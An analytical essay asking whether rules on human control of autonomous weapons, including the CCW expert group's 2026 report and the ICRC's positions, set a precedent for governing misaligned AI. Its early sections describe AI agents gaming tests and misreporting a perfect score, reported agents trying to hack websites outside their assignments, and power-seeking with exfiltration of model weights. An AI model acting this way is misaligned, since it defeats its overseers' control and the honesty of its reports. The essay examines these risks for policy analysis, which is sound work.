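# Whether rules on human control of weapons carry over to the risk of misaligned autonomous AI

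## Rules on human control of weapons and the risk of misaligned AI: the basic ideas

Many governments accept that a human, not a machine, should decide when to use lethal force, and some have taken the same position on nuclear weapons. Their rules on this ("weapons rules") range from binding law to draft texts, national policies and political pledges. AI companies have begun to release systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and researchers warn that such a system could pursue aims that nobody gave it. Some people see the weapons rules as a precedent for limiting what AI systems may do on their own. Others reply that those rules deal with a human decision at the point of harm, while an AI system with its own aims could gain power long before anyone fires a weapon.

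### Autonomous weapons and human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates it therefore cannot say beforehand exactly whom or what it will hit, or where and when. An autonomous weapon does not need AI. A landmine is a crude example, and some close-in defences that shoot down incoming missiles also qualify.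 A missile that steers itself towards a target its crew has picked does not count, and neither does a drone whose remote operator makes every decision to strike. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and a draft United Nations text, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), applies much the same test, which is whether the system can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening to perform those tasks.

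People who demand human control over such weapons want to protect lawful targeting, responsibility, human dignity and stability. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on the situation and can go out of date within minutes, since a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC holds that people must make them and cannot delegate them to a machine. Somebody also has to answer for an unlawful death, which a machine cannot do. The argument from human dignity holds that nobody should die because a sensor reading matched a stored profile, so it would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. The concern about stability is mostly about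 relations between governments, because weapons that react to one another faster than people can intervene might start or widen a fight that no government chose. A common name for the demand is "meaningful human control", which means that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power over it, to decide on its use of force and to answer for it.

### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or passing work to other agents. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this with little or no human oversight, and defines alignment as the work of making an AI system meet intended behaviour, goals and values. A misaligned system behaves in ways that serve goals its developers and users did not intend.

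Suppose a software team wants to improve a faulty program and asks an agent to raise the program's score on an automated test. The agent can also edit the test file, so it changes the test until wrong answers count as right, then reports a perfect score. It has followed the literal instruction but defeated its purpose. Training that rewarded high scores would be enough to produce this behaviour if editing the test was the easiest way to get one, even without malice or consciousness in the agent. Developers do encounter such behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over a hundred independent experts, it became more common during 2025 for models to find loopholes in evaluations.

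A larger worry than an altered test is that a system may have goals it could serve better with more computers, access or influence than its task permits. Researchers call the pursuit of these power-seeking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, collects several accounts of how power-seeking could end in loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop the system. How close that is remains in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (November 2026) cites misaligned agents that had since tried to hack government websites and outside companies. These attempts show that agents can go well outside their assignments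 in the real world, but they are not loss of control while the operators can still shut the agents down.

### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment differs from misuse in that no person need intend the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates the two by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Its example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and it uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases a model has merely absorbed from training. It treats simple mistakes as a separate category, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

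To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would use security and access restrictions to keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors. To deal with misalignment, they would first try to train the system to have the right goals and then, in case that fails, treat it as an untrusted insider and monitor what it does. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do something terrible. Some cases will involve both misalignment and misuse. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's computers.

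Some experimental evidence supports the claim that harm does not require a malicious actor. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents given legitimate, solvable assignments committed substantial violations outside those assignments, which nobody had asked them to do. This happened across a range of models and types of work, but only when two conditions were both present. The violations occurred in experiments and were much less serious than a permanent loss of control. The paper recommends ensuring that an agent on a long task retains the limits on what it may do as well as its objective.

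The difference matters for the comparison with weapons because a rule has to bind somebody. Weapons law already deals with harm that nobody wanted. A soldier who lays a mine seldom wants to kill the farmer who steps on it years later, but the soldier did choose to lay a weapon. When an AI system is misaligned, there may be no one who chose to use force or cause harm of any kind. A rule must then address people who meant no harm, most obviously the developer and the company that runs the system.

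### The precedent claim and the objection

Supporters of the precedent can argue that governments have the most to gain from handing decisions to fast machines in war, and the most to fear from a rival who does so first, yet have still accepted that people should make some judgements. The ICRC points out that the expert group on LAWS, in which states decide by consensus, has affirmed that human judgement is essential to the lawful use of such weapons, and that 70 states stressed the need for human control in a joint statement at the United Nations in 2022. If governments can accept limits under that much pressure, they should be able to accept them for civilian AI systems, some of which may come to endanger as many lives as a weapon does. The talks on weapons also give rival powers practice in defining autonomy and negotiating limits on it.

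The objection starts from what the existing rules cover. Many of the main IHL rules on fighting regulate "attacks", which a 1977 treaty defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". The ICRC takes a fairly wide view of when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, which is when a person activates the weapon, though other readings exist. It also insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, whatever tasks the machine then performs. On this view, an attack involves a weapon, an act of violence and a person who decided on it. A misaligned AI system could become dangerous without any of these. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a significant chance that the companies building the most advanced AI will hand over parts of their research to a misaligned agent, with permissions like those of an employee. No attack would have taken place at that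 point, so a company could lose control of its own system even if every government obeyed every weapons rule.

A defender of the rules can answer that weapons law applies before a weapon is used. States that have joined the 1977 treaty must check whether a new weapon would be lawful while they are still studying or developing it. This corrects any version of the objection that assumes the rules apply only when a weapon is used. But the reply is limited, because the duty is to review weapons, and a general-purpose AI model that writes software for its developer is not ordinarily a weapon.

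### Three ways a rule can carry over

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "carry over", which can mean at least three things. Weapons law has examples of each meaning that don't involve AI.

The first is coverage, which means that the rule already applies to the new case. If an army fielded a new type of rocket that its crews could not aim at any particular military target, the rocket would be unlawful even if no treaty mentioned it, because customary IHL (practice that states accept as law, with or without a treaty) forbids every weapon that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective. Whether a rule covers a case depends on the terms of the rule and the facts of the case.

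Extension takes more work, because the rule does not cover the new case as it stands and someone has to apply its principle there and give a reason why it should hold. For example, IHL prohibits area bombardment, which means treating several separate military targets in a town as one and bombing the whole area. In 1996 states applied that prohibition to mines and booby-traps in a revised protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which they also discuss LAWS. The ICRC attributes this step to concern for places where civilians are concentrated, which applies to mines as much as to bombs. An extension is only as strong as the reason for it, and it has to be made by someone with the authority to do so, in this case the states that agreed the protocol.

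A rule may also carry over as a political precedent, when its adoption makes a different rule easier to agree on. The usual example is landmines. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines outright in a 1997 treaty. A convention on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area, followed in 2008. The mine ban does not cover cluster munitions, but it may have made the later convention easier to agree on by giving governments and campaigners a model. The order of events does not prove this, since governments that had turned against weapons with indiscriminate effects might have signed both treaties anyway.

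The objection affects these three claims very differently. It is strong against the claim about coverage. If an agent copies itself to another company's servers without using a weapon or violence, a rule about attacks does not apply, however alarming the event is. Other laws might apply, such as those against computer intrusion, but they are not rules on human control of weapons.

Whether the principle of human control extends to misaligned AI depends on the reason given for it. The dignity argument concerns people whom a machine selects for death, and it barely applies to an agent that quietly acquires computing power. The demand that people understand a system well enough to direct and stop it seems easier to extend, because an AI company needs that ability as much as a commander does. Timing complicates even this extension. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article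 on limits for autonomous weapons, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control when the weapon is in use. For a misaligned agent, control may matter most at those earlier stages, when developers train and test it. Anyone extending the principle therefore has to explain why it should apply to stages that were treated as secondary for weapons.

The objection least weakens the claim that weapons rules could set a political precedent. Governments could learn from a treaty on LAWS how to agree on limits to machine autonomy, even if the treaty did not cover AI research. This would achieve less than a treaty that covered misaligned AI, since the LAWS treaty itself would not restrain any misaligned agent. The precedent would also depend on the outcome of the weapons talks, and A News reports that the CCW conference of November 2026 left open whether any instrument on LAWS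 will be legally binding. A non-binding text would also set a precedent, which negotiators on AI could copy.

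## What the weapons rules regulate: a human decision to use force

On 4 September 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body in which states negotiate over LAWS, adopted by consensus a report that is probably the most detailed text governments have agreed on human control of weapons. It contains "elements of an instrument", which states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker. The text is non-binding, according to Reuters in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In November, the CCW's review conference gave the group two years to develop an instrument, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

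The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft dated 18 December, shows how the elements developed. All of it was provisional, because states had agreed that no part had consensus until every part did, and they later changed it a good deal. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic, unofficial transcript of a meeting held the week after adoption, Austria's delegate complained about deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had made at the last minute. The December wording is therefore good evidence of what states were discussing but weaker evidence of what they accepted.

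### Whom the rules bind

In the December draft, IHL places obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". The parties include organised armed groups, since the draft covers civil wars as well as wars between states. A state must put its forces under a responsible chain of command and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. Among individuals, an officer who orders a strike, for example, is responsible for that decision and cannot transfer the responsibility to a machine. The list does not mention arms manufacturers, but the duties apply to them indirectly, through the state that buys their weapons or has jurisdiction over them.

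The same sentence can also bind two states differently. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it reads "must" in the text as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, according to another automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, so it does not accept that the GGE report commits it to those rules.

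The elements concern armed conflict. At the group's final session, Bangladesh wanted a reference to international law in general, so that it would include human rights law and the rules on state responsibility. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Israel wanted the paragraph to refer to IHL directly. When the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report, he described the standard as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". A police force that sent an autonomous weapon after a suspect in peacetime would still have to obey human rights law, but these elements would not cover it.

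### Which systems count

The December draft characterises a LAWS as a system that combines one or more weapons with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Roughly, identifying a target means working out what an object is, selecting it means choosing it as the thing to attack, and engaging it means applying force.

States argued at length about the word "identify". An earlier version had only "select and engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists the choice of functions among the week's most debated issues. Adding a function can narrow the definition, because a system must perform every listed function to qualify. If a soldier tells the machine what a tank looks like, someone could claim that a human has done the identifying.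 According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the revision that restored "identify" also added a subparagraph. The December draft's version of that subparagraph covers the soldier's case, because a weapon remains a LAWS even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. Another subparagraph includes weapons used only to damage objects or cause injury, despite the word "lethal".

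On the last evening of the talks, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation in the final version. States had considered proposals based on a system's intended purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. This makes it harder to avoid the characterisation by relabelling a system. A naval gun sold as an aid to human crews would count if it had a mode in which it found and fired on targets on its own. But the system must still include a weapon.

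He also recorded a distinction between a class of targets and a "specific group of targets". A system can still fall within the characterisation if it determines which objects to attack within a class, such as tanks. A specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation.

Opinions of the characterisation differ, partly because people judged different versions of it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the version in the July draft as workable and principled. Reuters reported after the adoption that one rights group thought states had watered the definition down. The United States, which had wanted flexibility elsewhere in the text, welcomed the final version as flexible and clear.

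### The act that triggers the duty

Most of the prohibitions in the December draft concern use. The draft bans using a LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, using one whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and directing one at civilians. Its clauses on manufacture, testing and legal review apply before a weapon is used, but its measures for human control mostly assume an operation in which somebody intends to apply force.

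Some campaigners have proposed a broader trigger. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty with a general obligation to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". Human Rights Watch based the duty on conduct rather than a specific system so that the drafters would not have to foresee every technology. The phrase would also cover law enforcement and algorithms used at any point in a targeting process that many people and machines share. The GGE elements apply only to systems that meet the characterisation of a LAWS. A program that recommends targets to a human crew is not a LAWS if the crew makes every decision to fire, but it could come under the wider duty. Both approaches still require a use of force, or at least a plan for one.

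The human decision need not come at the moment of impact. Canada told the final session that people could take the necessary actions before or during an attack. Israel listed several points at which a person might exercise judgement, including the design of the system, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom pointed to the article of the 1977 treaty that requires attackers to weigh expected harm against anticipated military advantage. Singapore added that IHL sets a prospective standard and does not require perfect prediction. The human decision is therefore a judgement, made in advance, about what an attack will probably do.

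### What people must do

The December draft lists measures for securing "context-appropriate human judgement and control" when forces use a LAWS. One is a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, paying particular attention to the effects of letting the system identify, select and engage targets. The assessment has to deal with the operation at hand, so a lawyer's approval of the weapon years earlier is not enough.

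The people responsible must also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. Under the draft, they can do this mainly by restricting the operation's target types, duration and area, and the number of engagements the weapon may carry out on its own. Each limit makes the effects easier for the commander to predict. A short search gives civilians less time to arrive, and a small area is easier to observe beforehand. A cap on engagements limits the damage if the weapon misidentifies targets. A related measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

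The draft then calls on states to ensure that people can deactivate a LAWS "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a munition with no radio link, which nobody could recall after launch, might satisfy this measure if it disabled itself when its search time ran out. That would limit how long a mistake could last, but a person who noticed the mistake could not stop the munition.

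Another measure would have barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. France later listed such limits among the matters missing from the adopted report.

According to In den Bosch, the adopted report still requires control and human judgement, specifies how people exercise them, and includes relevant measures. Some of the detail in earlier drafts had been removed. In its working paper, the ICRC objected that the July draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, which are military however they are being used. At the final session, the ICRC also asked states to restore the limit on the number of engagements. After the adoption, Panama regretted that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying judgement and control, as well as ethical considerations.

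States also reversed the order of the central phrase, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel had objected that the old order could lead people to think the text required ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Portugal raised the concern that control must be inherently human, and Greece, which preferred the old wording, could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only part of a broader set of controls. The new order seems to leave more room for controls that people build into a weapon or its mission, such as a boundary it cannot cross, provided a person has judged them sufficient. Italy said after the adoption that the report recognises both direct and indirect exercise of judgement and control.

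### A Pentagon directive and a nuclear statement

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that the department's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal order that binds the department, and the US government can change it without another state's agreement. It requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgement later, when they use force. The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgement to vary between weapons. For example, a defence against incoming missiles may leave a person far less time to decide than a strike on a building.

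The US-China statement on nuclear weapons is shorter. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi, in the White House's account, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political commitment with no legal force, no definition of control and no means of verification. It covers a single decision, whatever technology might otherwise make it, so it does not need to define a type of system. AI could still help interpret early-warning data, as long as a person decided whether to launch. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, but it is a recommendation and does not bind states either.

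### The dispute over what control demands

Nearly every government in the GGE accepts some role for people, but they disagree about how much of that role is compulsory. At the final session the ICRC insisted that all the control measures were required for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary from case to case. It said they were already a minimum, since they set no precise maximum for an operation's area or duration. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations and wanted them to depend on the context. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options. If a commander sets no time limit, the ICRC's position implies that a required measure is missing, while Canada's allows that the commander may have good reasons for relying on other measures.

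Russia told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If each state defines control for itself, two armies can use the same weapon in very different ways and both claim to control it.

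Türkiye denied that the references to control and human judgement set any legal standard beyond existing IHL or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC's position overlaps with Türkiye's. It also derives control from existing law, which requires users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons. The ICRC told the final session that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon system itself. People do have to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

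If the ICRC is right about existing law, commanders must already control the effects of their attacks, so it matters less that this part of the GGE report is non-binding. A binding instrument would make more difference where it went beyond existing law. The ICRC wants such an instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded soldiers. It also wants the instrument to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil-society organisations, wants every provision meant to prevent harm to be a legal requirement, and its executive director told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the last hours. An article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for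 the law of war at the US Military Academy, concludes that the final report does little more than reiterate existing IHL.

### A loitering munition over a valley

A loitering munition is an armed aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy artillery vehicles somewhere in a valley. The planning staff load a target profile for tracked artillery, and the munition can search for forty minutes. Nobody knows which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when. Although people chose the class of target, the munition picks the individual vehicle, so it counts as a LAWS as In den Bosch understands the term.

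The case would change if scouts had found a particular column of six vehicles and the commander had ordered an attack on those six, because the personnel would then have determined a specific group of targets. But In den Bosch also insisted that a system's capability is what matters, and this munition could still search on its own. It is not obvious how to reconcile his two statements in such a case, though IHL governs the strike either way.

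Before the launch, the staff must know what the profile will match in practice. If it also matches tracked excavators and there is a quarry in the valley, they must tell the commander. The commander then has to judge, for the whole area and the whole search, whether the munition is likely to hit only artillery and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. If refugees use the northern road in the evening, the commander can exclude the north, cut the search to fifteen minutes, choose another weapon or decide not to attack.

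Before launching the munition, the operator must check that its settings match the order and that nothing important has changed since the commander gave it. After launch, the munition works by itself, and the operator does not have to approve the particular vehicle it attacks.

Ten minutes into the search, an observer reports that a bus full of refugees has broken down beside an artillery vehicle. Under the 1977 treaty, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The operator can call off the munition only if there is a radio link. If there isn't, the commander should have allowed for such events before the launch by choosing a shorter search or a smaller area.

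At the GGE's final session, states discussed a proposal that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control and contradicted the notion of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully. The argument about time is weaker for a munition that circles for forty minutes, although an enemy might jam its radio link.

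The choice of target class matters as much as the link. Suppose the commander had loaded a profile for lorries. Artillery is military by nature, but a lorry may carry troops at one time and vegetables at another, and the munition's sensors may be unable to tell which. The ICRC's proposed restriction would rule out this mission. Without it, the commander would need good grounds to believe that no civilian lorries would enter the area during the search.

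If the munition hits an excavator at the quarry, the December draft would have the state investigate. The investigators would ask what the commander and staff knew, or should have found out, before the launch. An honest mistake based on reasonable information may not break any rule, but a commander who never asked what else the profile would match would be much harder to defend.

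## The case that weapons rules set a precedent for AI in general

In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre wrote an essay for people who worried about advanced AI but thought autonomous weapons were a side issue. He wrote on behalf of himself and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit he co-founded that is concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He gave three reasons for caring about the weapons: cheap drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons in general could make wars more likely to start or spread, and governing them is "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

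Aguirre was claiming a political precedent. He did not suggest that a weapons treaty would cover AGI.

### Why Aguirre expected a dry run to help

Much of Aguirre's case rests on similarities between the two problems, and the most important is that both can lead to a race. A government that fears its rival will field autonomous weapons first has a reason to hurry, as does a company or country that fears coming second to AGI, and people in a hurry tend to neglect safety. Aguirre observed that such races are easy to lose and very difficult to win. A competitor who drops out loses, but those who stay in can all lose too if the competition makes everyone less safe. If military powers avoided a race in autonomous weapons, they would show that rivals can each do better by holding back together.

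Armed forces and national governments are bound to be involved in autonomous weapons, and Aguirre thought that governments were also likely to take part in AGI and that armed forces at least might. He expected both fields to involve secrecy and information that is dangerous to publish. Any agreement would therefore have to work between parties that hide what they are building.

He also saw technical similarities. An autonomous weapon may meet situations unlike anything in its training data, and its users may be unable to say what it will do. Making it more capable does not necessarily make it safer. An early version might be dangerous because it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and a later one because it is very good at finding people. Obedience also poses a dilemma. A weapon that can refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful one, but human soldiers sometimes refuse to commit atrocities,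 and a weapon that can never refuse removes that barrier.

Aguirre thought the problem would get worse when autonomous weapons fought each other. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict, so each side has a reason to make its weapons less predictable. He thought this would add to the danger of fights too fast for people to stop, and compared it to the general problem of AI systems that people can't predict or effectively interrupt.

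One reader of the essay rejected this last comparison. The reader argued that in computer security, behaviour the designers do not understand is usually a weakness an attacker can use, so predictability and security mostly go together. Randomness helps only in a few well-understood places, such as the choice of a secret key. The reader also did not expect people to be aligning an AGI during a fight unless things had already gone badly wrong. The objection seems right about AGI under development, where the developer has no enemy who benefits from knowing how the system will behave. It weakens Aguirre's wider point less, since a developer needs to predict and interrupt the system too.

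Aguirre thought an agreement on autonomous weapons was unusually achievable. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in these weapons, the public disliked them, and no strong commercial lobby had yet formed to defend them. He called them the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to succeed in coordinating. He also argued for starting with a military agreement because bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has written principles on AI, tend to leave out military matters to make agreement easier. National power would be the main issue in the worst kind of AGI race, and governments that had agreed only on civilian matters would have no practice negotiating over it.

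His idea of success was a ban on some well-defined classes of autonomous weapons rather than all of them. He suggested beginning with those that are easy to abuse and offer major powers little military advantage, such as small drones that kill people. Missile defences would probably remain legal. For weapons they did not prohibit, states could agree on human control, export limits and ways of tracing an attack to whoever launched it.

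### The moral argument is a separate one

Aguirre also believed that delegating the decision to take a human life to a machine is a deep moral error. This belief is independent of the dry-run argument, which is that a treaty would give rival powers practice in restraint that could carry over to AGI. Someone could support a treaty for either reason while rejecting the other.

In a 2017 article on autonomous weapons and the right to a dignified life, Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued against force without meaningful human control on grounds of human dignity. He also proposed meaningful human control as a guide for AI more generally.

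The precedent is easiest to see where a machine makes a decision about a particular person. If a program refuses a prisoner parole, the prisoner can complain, as the target of a weapon could, that no human considered the case. Aguirre made a related point when he named the courts as another place where societies could work out which decisions they should not delegate. An AI agent that secretly rents computing power has not judged anybody, so demanding human control of it would need another justification, such as safety.

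*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, a 2025 position paper, relies much more on safety. It distinguishes three levels of autonomy, the highest of which is for systems that can develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. It argues that AI must not reach that level, citing recent examples of misaligned behaviour and other risks. This argument does apply to an agent that acquires computing power for its own ends, but the threshold may be too high to cover every misaligned system. The agent that edits a test to get a perfect score got its objective from people, who may even be supervising it, so it could be misaligned while well below full autonomy.

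These moral and safety arguments don't depend on diplomacy. If the talks in Geneva collapsed, Aguirre's dry run would have failed, but Heyns's reason for human control would be as good or bad as before.

Elias Carayannis and John Draper connect rules on war to advanced AI more directly, by proposing a universal peace treaty to constrain the dangers of artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. They worry that if one appears in a world that still treats war as normal, a state might use it to seek domination, or the system might wage war on its own behalf. The treaty would avoid the problem of defining an autonomous weapon because it addresses the wars for which a state would want one. But because a treaty binds states, it could give a government less reason to build a superintelligence for war without placing any obligation on a system that was already acting for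 itself. It would also require much more of governments than a limit on one type of weapon, so agreement is unlikely to be easier.

### What Aguirre's critics said

The most direct challenge to the dry run was about who would build AGI. One commenter gave at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from an attempt to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and treaties about war did not seem to the commenter the right tool for that. Aguirre largely agreed. He said that if the private sector developed AGI, with governments and armed forces in a secondary role, the weapons work would be less relevant as a precedent and bodies like the OECD would matter more. Nobody knew which would happen, so he wanted to prepare for several possibilities.

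His concession has become more important since 2020. Private companies now build the most advanced general-purpose systems and sell access to them, which is close to the situation in which he expected the weapons work to matter less. Governments could take a bigger part later, but for now negotiators learn little about inspecting a company's training run from bargaining over artillery and drones.

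Critics also doubted that anyone could write a workable rule limiting autonomy. Requiring a "human in the loop" might achieve nothing if the human sits in an office and presses "confirm" without understanding the basis for the machine's decision. One critic compared it to a law against fake news in social media feeds, which sounds simple but is hard to write. Aguirre accepted that the problem was hard, but he said that experts his group had brought together to discuss what might work had produced plenty of good ideas.

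The diplomats have since proved him partly right by agreeing on a characterisation of LAWS. But without the weapon and the target, little of it would help to classify an agent that writes software. Negotiators could borrow the experience of drafting it, including the choice to use capability rather than intended purpose as the test.

Another reader pointed out that military drones are steered by software much like what universities, farm technology firms and delivery companies are developing for peaceful purposes. Unless governments also restricted that civilian work, which the reader thought politically impossible, there would be no technical barrier to breaking a ban on the weapons. Aguirre replied that determined people would probably always be able to build some such weapons, but that amateurs working in secret are a much smaller danger than an open arms race between major powers. That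 is a good answer for drones, but it is less reassuring for AGI because a single misaligned system might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The longest dispute was about whether regulation does more harm than good. One critic argued that international agreements and domestic laws have to be simple and withstand people looking for loopholes, and that they are much harder to repeal than to pass. The critic thought FLI had campaigned for rules without showing that any particular rule would help. The critic added that if governments imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would expect later rules to be just as bad and might resist those aimed at AGI, including useful ones.

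Aguirre answered that armed forces cannot avoid having some policy on autonomous weapons, and that an international agreement makes some options sensible that no country would choose alone. He also doubted that goodwill runs out in this way, because he thought each agreement provides methods and examples for others. He compared a weapons treaty to the conventions on biological weapons and on outer space, which he thought had made the world more stable without damaging the industries involved. The critic replied that the space treaty had left private companies unsure what they could own on the Moon or an asteroid.

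Neither man's favourite example proves much. The biological weapons convention has no system of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The convention may still have prevented other programmes by making the weapons disreputable. A treaty without verification would be a poor model for AGI, where one secret programme could matter a great deal. Both accounts of trust are plausible, and which is right probably depends on whether the weapons rule works.

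Some critics denied that weapons were the easy case, because arms manufacturers could lobby for them and national security is a powerful argument in any country's politics. One commenter expected agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing to be easier, and predicted that any advantage the weapons case had would shrink as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that an agreement on something armed forces do not care about would prove very little. The reply makes sense, but it is in some tension with his claim that weapons are easy, because the more an agreement requires armed forces to give up, the more it proves and the less likely they are to accept it.

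### The talks from 2014 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and their record helps show how easy the weapons are to regulate. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss the weapons and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. They then set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. By 2018 it was considering four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how people and machines interact and how existing law applies, or no new legal measures.

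In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. In its report that year, the group also called on developers to consider the risk of civilian casualties during design, development, testing and deployment.

Progress then stopped for a while, as the group failed to agree on a substantive report for its 2020 session or on conclusions in 2021. At the review conference that December, a majority of the CCW's 125 members said for the first time that they wanted curbs on these weapons, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The conference did not agree to negotiations, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) attributes mainly to Russia, the United States, India and Israel. A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct attracted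 little support. In the end the conference told the group to consider "possible measures" during ten days of meetings in 2022.

In 2023 states gave the group the more definite task of formulating the elements of an instrument, without deciding beforehand what kind of instrument it would be. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). A year later the number of states in favour of negotiating had reached 76 (Human Rights Watch, *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

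The group adopted its report by consensus that same week. Reuters reported that the United States and Russia still preferred national guidelines to binding international rules. In the autumn the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC said 163 states supported that call, in a statement quoted by A News.

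The figures of 76 and 163 are not directly comparable, because the General Assembly includes dozens of countries that have not joined the CCW, and a government can vote for a non-binding resolution without preparing to sign a treaty. The vote is good evidence that most governments want rules, or at least want to be seen supporting them. It is much weaker evidence of what the countries with the most advanced weapons want, and Aguirre's argument depends on those countries.

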